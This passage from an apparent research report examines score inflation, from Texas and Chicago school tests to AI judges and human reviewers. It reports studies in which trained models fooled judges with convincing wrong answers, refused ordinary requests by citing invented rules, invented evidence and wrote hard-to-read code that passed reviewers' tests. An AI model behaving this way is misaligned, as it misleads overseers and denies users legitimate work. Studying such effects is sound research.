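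The gap between white and black pupils narrowed on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP, and it ended up about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. The state test may have been too easy to distinguish among the best pupils, which would have made the gap look smaller.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-grade pupils in 20 Texas schools. School averages contain less random variation than individual scores, so correlations between tests are usually higher across schools than across pupils. The correlation between a science test and an open-ended maths test rose from 0.55 across pupils to 0.78 across schools, but the correlation between the state maths test and the same open-ended test fell from 0.46 to 0.02. This could happen if schools differed widely in how much they prepared pupils for the state test. However, the 20 schools were not a representative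 sample, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

Chicago introduced high-stakes testing in 1996–97, and this clear starting date makes it easier to separate the effect of the stakes from earlier trends. Pupils in three grades had to reach minimum scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up, and schools with low reading scores risked losing their staff. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that by 2000 scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.20 higher in reading than predicted, after allowing for earlier trends and changes in the pupils. Cities without such a policy saw no similar rise.

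Chicago pupils also took a state test that did not count towards promotion or probation. Their scores on it had been catching up with those in other Illinois cities, but in the third and sixth grades they didn't catch up any faster when the policy began. Before 1995, however, the state test had been the one schools worried about, so some of the earlier progress on it may have been inflated. Less preparation for it afterwards may also have hidden real learning.

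Jacob then looked at individual questions, comparing groups of pupils who had taken the same form of the Iowa test. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills and by 1.7 on more complex ones. It rose by nearly 5.7 points for computation with fractions, but did not rise for choosing strategies to solve word problems. This suggests that teachers shifted their emphasis towards skills the Iowa test covered heavily.

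In reading, the gains were similar across types of question but larger towards the end of the test. After adjusting for difficulty, they were 3.6 points on the first fifth of the test and nearly 6.7 on the last fifth. Jacob interprets this as a sign that pupils who used to give up towards the end now kept trying. Extra effort of this kind raises a score without any new learning, and pupils may not repeat it on a test that doesn't count.

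### When the tests measure different things

One objection is that the two tests may cover different content. Education Week (2008) discusses a version of this from the policy analyst Kevin Carey, who attributed the gap to a mismatch between state standards and the standards behind national tests. On this view, teachers did what the state asked, and a national test is the wrong measure of their success.

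In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (2005), Koretz argues that policymakers cannot rely on aligning tests with standards alone to prevent score inflation. He points out that even a perfectly aligned test covers only a sample of the standards, and that scores become inflated if teachers neglect other material that people assume the scores represent.

The objection does matter for interpreting a gap, because what a gap means depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the state in the ten-topic example cared only about the four tested topics, the extra 9 points from shifted emphasis would be real improvement. True quality would then have risen by 12 points, and only the 5 points from coaching would be inflation.

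Differences in test content explain some of the gaps less well than others. The district had chosen Test C itself, and the open-ended test was designed to match Test B's content. The evidence that content doesn't explain the gap is weaker for Texas, because Klein and colleagues did not compare the two tests' content in detail. They relied partly on the argument that reading and maths can't be very different in Texas from elsewhere. In Chicago, the state test put somewhat more emphasis on problem-solving, which could explain part of the difference.

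Nonpartisan Education Review criticises studies of this kind for not controlling for test content or for how schools administer the tests. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the 1991 evidence comes from an unidentified district with unidentified tests. This prevents others from checking how similar the tests were, but Koretz and colleagues say many districts refused to take part because of the political risk, so without anonymity there might have been no study.

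The most recent comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), covers the whole country. It used state tests whose scales had stayed the same and compared 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.045 standard deviations every two years. Better alignment and inflation could each produce this difference, and the study does not separate them.

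It also estimates that since 2015, a state whose own test scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations more than the average state's has had an expected NAEP gain only about 0.02 above average. State test trends are still useful because NAEP tests small samples and its two-year changes are noisy. By correcting the state gains for the average difference and shrinking them in this way, reardon and colleagues could estimate a state's true NAEP trend more accurately than the observed NAEP change does.

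### When researchers rebuilt ImageNet

In one well-known machine learning case, gains did carry over to a second test. Researchers had spent years competing to classify the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, then ran existing models on both sets.

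Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the ranking of the models largely held. Each extra point on the old set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old images, the highest-scoring models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images whose labels human annotators agreed on more often, the fall disappeared.

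The fall in accuracy is not in itself evidence of inflation, because a harder test lowers every score without necessarily reducing the differences between models. Developers need those differences to judge whether a newer model is better.

### Choosing which result to publish

Public leaderboards for language models can give developers more ways to select for a score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test several variants privately on the voting site Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

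If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in their ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the winner would remove this inflation, but not an advantage from a style that voters overrate.

Some companies also received far more of the site's conversations than others, and could train on them. Singh and colleagues tested how much such training helps by fine-tuning models on different mixes of data. When 70% of the mix came from the site, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, did not improve. MMLU measures something different, so the gain may not all have been inflation. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

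### Why the ImageNet gains held up

Teachers knew a great deal about the official test, because Texas published its questions after each round and the next year's were very similar. ImageNet researchers could look at the test images too, but by convention they trained on other images and used the test set only to measure accuracy. They mainly got a single percentage for each model, from which they could learn little about how to classify particular images correctly.

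Selecting models by that percentage also puts only weak optimisation pressure on them. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the random choice of 50,000 test images gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points. If researchers compared 1,000 equally good models with independent errors, the top score would overstate that model's accuracy by only about 0.6 points, or about 0.9 with a million models. Researchers who adjust each model in response to the last result can inflate scores more, but results on the rebuilt test set showed little sign of this.

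Selecting models by their accuracy on a large test set mainly risks the regressional mechanism, one of the four behind Goodhart's law, and the error is small. Teachers, however, could change the work itself by moving hours from one topic to another or practising one type of question every day. They could therefore exploit errors that a larger sample of the same questions would not have reduced.

The second tests also differed in how closely they resembled the first. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure, so their test set is much like the parallel form of Test B. Pupils kept their scores on that form too, even though their maths scores were inflated when judged by other measures. Results on the rebuilt test set are therefore good evidence that models had not overfitted to particular photographs, but weaker evidence that they had become better at recognising objects in general.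 Testing for general improvement would require images from different sources, just as Koretz and colleagues needed a test in a different format as well as new questions.

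## Transfer between AI judges

Gains with one AI judge are easy to check with another, which can grade the same outputs. But the second judge is also a language model, so it may share many of the first judge's errors. The clearest experiments therefore use school maths problems with known answers, so that researchers can measure how much of a gain is real.

### Wrong answers that convince other judges

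*More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes one of these experiments, in which a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned from its own verdicts (self-play). The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the answer key. It then trained on preference pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Across three runs, the judge accepted an average of 71.6% of answers to 1,319 test problems before training and 93.8% afterwards. The share of answers that were correct was 20.9% before training and 20.2% afterwards.

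A control experiment kept the same data and training method but used the answer key, instead of the judge's verdicts, to decide which answers to prefer. This raised accuracy by 3 points and hardly changed the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the judge's acceptance rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The inflated acceptance rate therefore came from optimising against the judge rather than from the training method alone.

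Accuracy was so low because the study made the model answer without reasoning at length, and this affects how large the inflation can get. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct equals

(share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share correct × share of correct answers rejected)

so it can never exceed the share of wrong answers. With about 80% of answers wrong, the gap reached 73.5 points. In a single run on related problems where the model could reason at length, it started with 83.6% of its answers correct, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

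Four other judges, none of them used in training, then assessed the answers from before and after training. The table shows the most conservative of the three runs. Its last two columns combine the judges' error rates with the accuracy figures above.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All answers accepted, before and after | Rise as a share of the training judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
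| Qwen3, 4B (training judge) | 65%, 91% | 72%, 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 59%, 83% | 66%, 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57%, 77% | 65%, 80% | 75% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76%, 92% | 81%, 93% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48%, 57% | 54%, 58% | 24% |

Accuracy did not rise, so every rise in the table is inflation. Most of it also appeared with the two larger judges from the policy's own family, and less appeared with the judges from other families. The Gemma judge's acceptance rate had little room to rise, since it started at 81%. Four judges are too few to show that family explains the difference, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found no such advantage for judges from other providers.

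The Llama judge's verdicts became much less useful, even though its rise was small. Before training, it accepted 75% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones. Afterwards, it accepted 65% and 57%, so the difference shrank from 27 points to 8. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was the best at separating right from wrong, the difference fell from 38 points to 17. In the two-reviewer model too, a second reviewer is worse at ranking work that a similar reviewer has already favoured.

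Inflation also carried over in the opposite direction, from a Gemma judge to a Qwen3 judge. The study repeated the self-play training five times with a Gemma model as both policy and judge. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the acceptance rate did not rise. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then judged the answers from three of the five runs. Before training, it accepted about 35% of the wrong answers. After training, it accepted 62% and 64% in the two runs where the Gemma judge's acceptance rate had risen, but only 31% in the run where it had not. Wrong answers therefore became more convincing to the Qwen3 judge only when the policy had learned to fool the Gemma judge.

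### Answers that fooled a weak judge

A policy trained against a weak judge may learn tricks that don't work on other judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which trained two small policies against separate judges, tested this by giving a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes. The study again used the answer key to determine which answers were wrong.

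Depth again measures how far the false-positive rate has moved towards 100%. For answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, the Llama judge's depth was 0.05 with the smaller policy and −0.18 with the larger one. The negative value means the Llama judge accepted these answers less often than it had accepted wrong answers from before training. For answers that had fooled the judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the depth ranged from 0.07 to 0.36.

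One possible explanation is that the weakest judge was too lenient. By late in training, it accepted 98% or 99% of wrong answers, so the policy did not need to write persuasively to earn the reward. A policy trained against a stricter judge has to produce wrong answers that look more like correct ones, and these may also convince other judges. The study did not test this explanation. It did check a simpler possibility, that weak judges miss arithmetic slips that stronger judges catch, but such slips were about equally common in answers that fooled the weakest, middle and strongest judges (10, 12 and 9 out of 40).

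If the explanation is right, a policy trained against a stronger judge exploits that judge less, but a held-out judge is less likely to detect the exploits that remain.

The evidence for this is thin because only one outside judge was tested. The figures for the strongest Qwen judge also include some correct answers that the software had misread as wrong. In addition, the test used only answers that a Qwen judge had accepted. If the judges share errors, the Llama judge would accept such answers more often than average even without training, so training may account for only part of the positive values.

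### High scores from every judge

Open-ended requests, such as writing an essay, have no answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold evaluator. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that it gave to a large collection of responses. These models then served as judges for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold evaluator graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

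Some of the training judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most policies trained against the immediate judges eventually earned the maximum score from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Using a larger judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a rise would have counted as an improvement in true quality.

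Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, which started from Llama 3.1. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as writing an essay, by citing an invented rule, and to add text saying that the refusal was correct. The gold evaluator gave these responses high scores. The researchers rewrote the evaluator's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the evaluator still failed to detect it.

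The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training, compares each response with one from a baseline model. The benchmark's requests differ from those used in training, and the training judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them. The table shows scores for the policy, a second version trained against a judge that compared pairs, and two leading models of 2025.

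| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, trained against a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, trained against a judge that scores single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

A developer who saw only these scores might have concluded that a small model had caught up with one of the best available. The training judge, the gold evaluator and GPT-4.1 all favoured its outputs, but none of them reliably checked whether the user had got what they asked for. They could therefore have agreed whether quality had improved greatly or not at all, and the researchers could find out which only by reading the outputs. Policies that started from two other models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

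A further experiment suggests why the gold evaluator's scores were inflated too. The reasoning judges had first been trained to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning to match its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation stage, the judges still agreed with the gold evaluator fairly well on fixed examples (85 and 86 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, against 86 and 89 with imitation). However, policies trained against these judges earned high scores from them but not from the gold evaluator.

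Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold evaluator's reasoning to train policies that the gold evaluator rates highly. In this report's terms, imitation may have turned private errors into shared ones by giving the training judge the gold evaluator's weaknesses along with its standards. The level of agreement between the two does not show whether this has happened. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters, which received a rubric written by the gold evaluator for each request, reached an agreement of 90, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but policies trained against it still lost their gold scores.

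These results also fit the explanation for the weak Qwen judge. If a judge has an easily exploited error that other judges don't share, the policy can earn full marks without finding a trick that works on the others. Without such an error to exploit, the policy may keep searching until it finds one that other judges share.

### Gains that held under other judges

A gain can also hold under a different judge because the work has improved. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used automated prompt search on an agent that writes reports with citations. After each batch of tasks, a second model read the agent's working and the judges' comments, then rewrote the agent's instructions. A report scored zero if its main answer was wrong. Otherwise, its score was a weighted average of four checks: whether each link worked, the source was relevant,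 the source supported the claim, and the citations were numbered properly.

The researchers tested the new instructions on 500 tasks that shared no topics with those used in the search. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. In two further runs of the search, the gains were 0.130 and 0.112.

The agent, the model that rewrote its instructions and the judges all came from OpenAI, so Lumer and colleagues regraded 12 tasks with a judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8. On those tasks, the gain was 0.129 with the outside judge and 0.069 with the original ones. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger with the outside judge, because a single report that drops from 0.9 to zero for a wrong main answer changes the average by 0.075, which is more than the difference between the two results. Still, the check suggests that the gain did not depend on the original judges.

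Better evidence comes from the parts of the score that depend little on a judge's opinion. On a sample of 200 test tasks, the average score for working links rose from 0.83 to 0.91. A program can check links by looking up each address in the agent's document collection. The share of reports with the right main answer rose from 89.5% to 92.5%. This check compares the report with a known answer and uses an AI judge only when text matching fails. The score for whether sources supported the claims rose from 0.53 to 0.62, but only AI judges measured it.

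The new instructions help explain why the gain held. They told the agent to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, confirm that the page supported the claim, and cite only pages in its collection. Most reviewers who check sources would give credit for answers written this way. On 100 tasks, a version of the prompt with only the general rules gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, but the 0.047 estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

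The search also copied answers to the training questions into the instructions, a possible way to exploit the score. By the end, these answers took up about half of the text, but they did not help. The agent improved by about as much on those questions as on new topics.

In a separate experiment, Lumer and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback. With itemised comments, the search raised the score on 120 new tasks by an average of 0.075. With only a single number, the score fell by 0.021. Unlike a low score, a comment that a link does not work gives the search something specific to fix. Finer scoring and repeated scoring made no clear difference.

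This comparison has only two runs for each kind of feedback. In one single-score run, the search found no improvement. In the other, the score rose on the tasks used to choose the instructions but fell on new tasks. The original family of judges graded every version, so the experiment shows what carried over to new topics but not to another judge. Itemised criteria alone did not prevent exploitation in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, where training used only the total score.

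In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) report another gain that held with other judges, but without ground truth to check it against. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer open-ended questions and to predict how GPT-5.4 would score each answer on five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training alternated between a phase that rewarded both good answers and accurate predictions and a phase that taught the model the judge's actual scores without directly training the answers. The whole process used only 160 different examples.

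The predictions became more accurate on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.4 also preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 52% to 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The average quality score rose by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little gain to inflate. Zhang and colleagues report that the gains in quality and prediction persisted with two judges that were not used in training. They interpret this as evidence that the model had learned a general notion of quality rather than one judge's preferences.

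The results would look the same if the model had learned preferences that all three judges share. Lumer and colleagues could point to working links and correct answers, but Zhang and colleagues' only supporting evidence came from more AI judges. That evidence shows that the gain does not depend on GPT-5.4, but it does not show whether a person would find the answers better.

### Why AI judges make the same mistakes

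In the self-play study, judges from three model families often made the same mistakes. Before training, the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges accepted 65%, 76% and 48% of the policy's wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 24% of the time (0.65 × 0.76 × 0.48). They did so 44% of the time.

The study found a similar overlap for programming problems, where hidden tests showed which programs worked. Two Qwen judges of different sizes and a Gemma judge all accepted the same 16% of faulty programs, compared with about 7% if their mistakes had been independent. In both cases, the overlap existed before the policy had trained against any of these judges.

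Some transfer would occur even between judges with nothing in common, because some wrong answers are harder to spot than others. A solution with one error in its last line will fool more reviewers of every kind than one that makes no sense. The figures therefore don't show that the judges learned the same errors from the same data.

Training then increased the overlap. In the self-play experiment, there were 255 cases where all three judges accepted the policy's wrong maths answer after training, but not all three had before. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the policy's earlier answer. The policy had received verdicts only from its own judge, but it found answers that the other two also accepted.

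*More Convincing, Not More Correct* attributes this to how judges read a finished answer. Without an answer key, a judge tends to assess whether the answer looks right, and answers that look right to one model tend to look right to another. The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were neatly set out but contained faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before, so length and unusual formatting do not explain why they were convincing.

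An experiment with the judge's instructions supports this account. When the 4-billion-parameter judge was told to work out the answer itself and then score the one it had been shown, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%. A Llama judge accepted 3.5% under the same rule. Both judges could therefore solve most of the problems, and their mistakes came from starting with someone else's solution.

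This explanation applies only where the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, having to commit to its own solution first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly more prone to inflation, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same requirement made a judge with 8 billion parameters less prone to it. Judges that cannot solve the task may share errors because they lack the same knowledge.

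Models may also score work by similar standards. Before any training, the Qwen3 model that Zhang and colleagues used could already predict GPT-5.4's scores well above chance after seeing a few examples, although the two models come from different companies. Both models may recognise real quality, in which case a policy trained to score well with one should also do better work for the other. But they could also overrate the same things. Accurate predictions don't show which explanation is right, because they reproduce the judge's errors too.

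### Whether judges favour related models

A judge might also overrate work by models from its own family. Unlike shared error, this bias depends on which model wrote the work. If it occurs, a gain made with a judge from the same family could partly disappear under a judge from another. Lumer and colleagues brought in a judge from another company for this reason, citing earlier research which reported that language models recognise and favour their own writing.

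To compare the judges with a person, one of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The OpenAI judge and Claude each agreed with the researcher 80% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The OpenAI judge disagreed nine times, and in seven of those cases it accepted a citation that the researcher had rejected. However, it was too strict in all ten of its mistakes about whether a source was relevant. The researchers report that the OpenAI judge was the more lenient where the two companies' judges differed.

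A lenient judge might be equally lenient towards every model, so leniency alone does not establish favouritism. To tell them apart, the same judges would need to grade work by models from both families. The self-play experiments come close to this, since they include Qwen and Gemma judges grading Qwen and Gemma policies before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted from the Qwen policy | Wrong answers accepted from the Gemma policy |
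|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 65% | 35% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 54% |

The larger effect is that the Qwen policy's wrong answers were more convincing to both judges, including the Gemma judge, which accepted more of them than of the Gemma policy's. The Gemma judge was also more lenient than the other judge, by 11 points for the Qwen policy and 19 points for the Gemma policy. A mild preference for related models would produce this roughly 8-point difference between the two gaps, but the policies answered different numbers of test problems, and a difference this small could have other causes.

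## Human reviewers and the work optimised for them

The experiments with AI judges don't show whether people would make the same mistakes. People usually make the final decision about an agent's work, such as whether to act on a report, merge code or publish research. Optimisation can affect their judgement if a developer trains the agent either on human verdicts or on the verdicts of a machine that shares some human errors.

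### Which errors get past a reviewer

Suppose a set of draft reports contains 100 errors. Of these, 80 are obvious, and a human reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one. The other 20 are subtle, and she has a 20% chance of catching each of those. The agent corrects every error she catches and sends the reports back. She then reads them again, with the same chances of catching each remaining error.

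| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of the errors she would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 80 | 20 | 76% |
| After one review | 8 | 16 | 43% |
| After two reviews | 0.8 | 12.8 | 24% |

The reports now have fewer than 14 errors instead of 100, but the reviewer would miss three-quarters of those that remain, even though her skill hasn't changed. Anyone who had tested her on first drafts would trust her final approval too much.

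Training can have a worse result if it makes one kind of wrong answer less probable and another kind more probable, instead of removing errors. Suppose each answer contains at most one error, and training changes the mix of errors to the one in the last row without changing how often the agent is wrong. The reviewer's false-positive rate then rises from 24% to 76%, with no improvement in the work. Only a measure of true quality can show whether optimisation has removed errors or replaced them with less visible ones.

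### The argument about automated alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this concern to research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research and each generation helps assess the next. The assessment estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be confidently wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

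Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful agent would cause serious harm by giving it the chance, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests. Someone must then decide how much that evidence reveals about the agent's behaviour after deployment, and combine the results of many studies that may all depend on the same mistaken assumption. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. If so, training agents on human approval will teach them to produce some errors that people approve of.

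Later experiments expose many such errors in most fields, but in alignment research an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. One is optimisation pressure. Another is that agents may make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model under test. A reviewer might miss this because a human colleague would be unlikely to do it. Agents may also share errors because they share weights and training data, produce more research than people can check properly, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. These last four problems could arise even if nobody had optimised the agents for approval.

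A held-out reviewer may catch errors that the agent has learned to get past the original reviewers, but has no such advantage with an argument that nobody can follow.

### Human researchers also write for reviewers

One reply is that human research faces the same pressure. Journals, funders and hiring committees select researchers whose work impresses reviewers, and researchers learn what reviewers will accept. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains undetected errors. They mention the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. They claim that AI research is optimised for human approval more than human research is, but they don't measure the difference.

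There are reasons to expect a large difference. In one experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the policy received 256 verdicts in each training step, far more than a researcher gets from referees in a year. Those verdicts were also its only reward, whereas a human researcher may want to know the answer or worry that others will fail to reproduce the result. These motives don't always prevent bad work, so the reply is more convincing for fields where mistakes are rarely discovered.

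Random disagreement between reviewers also limits how well human researchers can learn to please them. The machine learning conference NeurIPS measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. These figures are consistent because if each committee accepts 50 of 200 papers and they disagree on 50, each has accepted 25 papers that the other rejected.

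An author can't learn much from a verdict that would have gone the other way with different reviewers. However, a developer who can generate papers cheaply can benefit from the randomness by submitting many and reporting only the acceptances, which is another example of the regressional mechanism. If a worthless paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 independent submissions have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

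Human and AI research therefore seem to differ only in degree, by an unknown amount. Developers often train AI agents against automated reviewers instead of human ones, so it also matters whether human reviewers make the same errors.

### Reading questions and programs under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to mislead people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two older models with 7 billion parameters each. In the reading task, a model saw a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

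The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, each against a different reward model. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

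Held-out human reviewers then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

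| Training reviewer | Rise in human approval | Human false-positive rate, before and after | Wrong human verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reading arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Two simplest tests for each program | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. After the model was trained against the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

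Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues designed the reward for programs to resemble human judgement. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the reward but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness. If the reward's errors had been unrelated to the evaluators' errors, only correctness would have linked the reward to the verdicts, and their correlation could not have exceeded 0.49. The higher figure therefore suggests that the reward and the evaluators shared errors.

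One pair of faulty programs shows how this worked. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its clear structure made the error easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote. It was also harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

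In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### A challenge to the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR 2026). After reviewing the code, they concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and that these bugs may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

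The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. But if the bugs affected only the training, the human verdicts still show that people approved the trained models' wrong answers more often. The experiments are better evidence that people can miss errors that a machine reviewer accepts than that normal training produces such errors. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one experiment, so the others still need to be repeated with the bugs fixed.

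### Solutions trained to convince a small model

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied whether work that a small model can check is also easier for people to check. They trained a large model from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths problems in two roles, helpful and misleading. They rewarded it for correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the misleading role, provided that a much smaller model, the verifier, rated the solution as correct. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the misleading ones.

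Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. Results varied with the solver's reward.

| What the solver earned rewards for | Contractors' accuracy as training went on |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Fell |
| Correct solutions that convinced the verifier (helpful) | Rose |
| Wrong solutions that convinced the verifier (misleading) | Fell |
| Any solution that convinced the verifier | No significant change |

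The solver trained only for correct answers became the best at maths, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Work can therefore become harder to review even when nobody has optimised it for a reviewer's approval.

Training the helpful solver for the small verifier also made its work easier for people to judge and quicker for them to check. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as before training and much more often correct, though it solved fewer problems than the solver trained only for correct answers.

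The misleading solver's mistakes became subtler. Early solutions often contained several obvious errors, while later ones might go wrong only in translating a sentence into an equation. The contractors still judged a fairly high share of these solutions correctly, but their accuracy fell from round to round. This result and the one in the table's last row come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed in some respects. The evidence that clarity carries over from a small model to people is therefore stronger than the evidence that deception does.

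The last row is closest to ordinary optimisation against a reviewer, because the solver's reward depended only on the verifier's score. In each round, training continued until fewer than 20% of the solver's answers were correct. The solutions did not become measurably easier for people to judge. The helpful solver's reward also depended on an answer key, so its success doesn't show that a small AI judge would improve the clarity of open-ended work, such as a research report.

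The size of the verifier mattered too. Training went similarly when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the solver's. Verifiers that had used only a ten-thousandth as much made training unstable, and the solver became weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the solver, the solver did well at maths but people found its solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

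### Code that passes its tests

Software projects allow a direct comparison between automated and human reviewers. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, uses tests to grade the code that a model writes to fix each problem. Four active maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 fixes written by five models released between 2024 and 2025. Without knowing who or what had written each fix, the maintainers decided whether they would accept it.

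The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, the comparison divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests would not have made it into the projects.

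Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly passed them. The maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. Part of the gap therefore comes from a difference in what each review is meant to assess.

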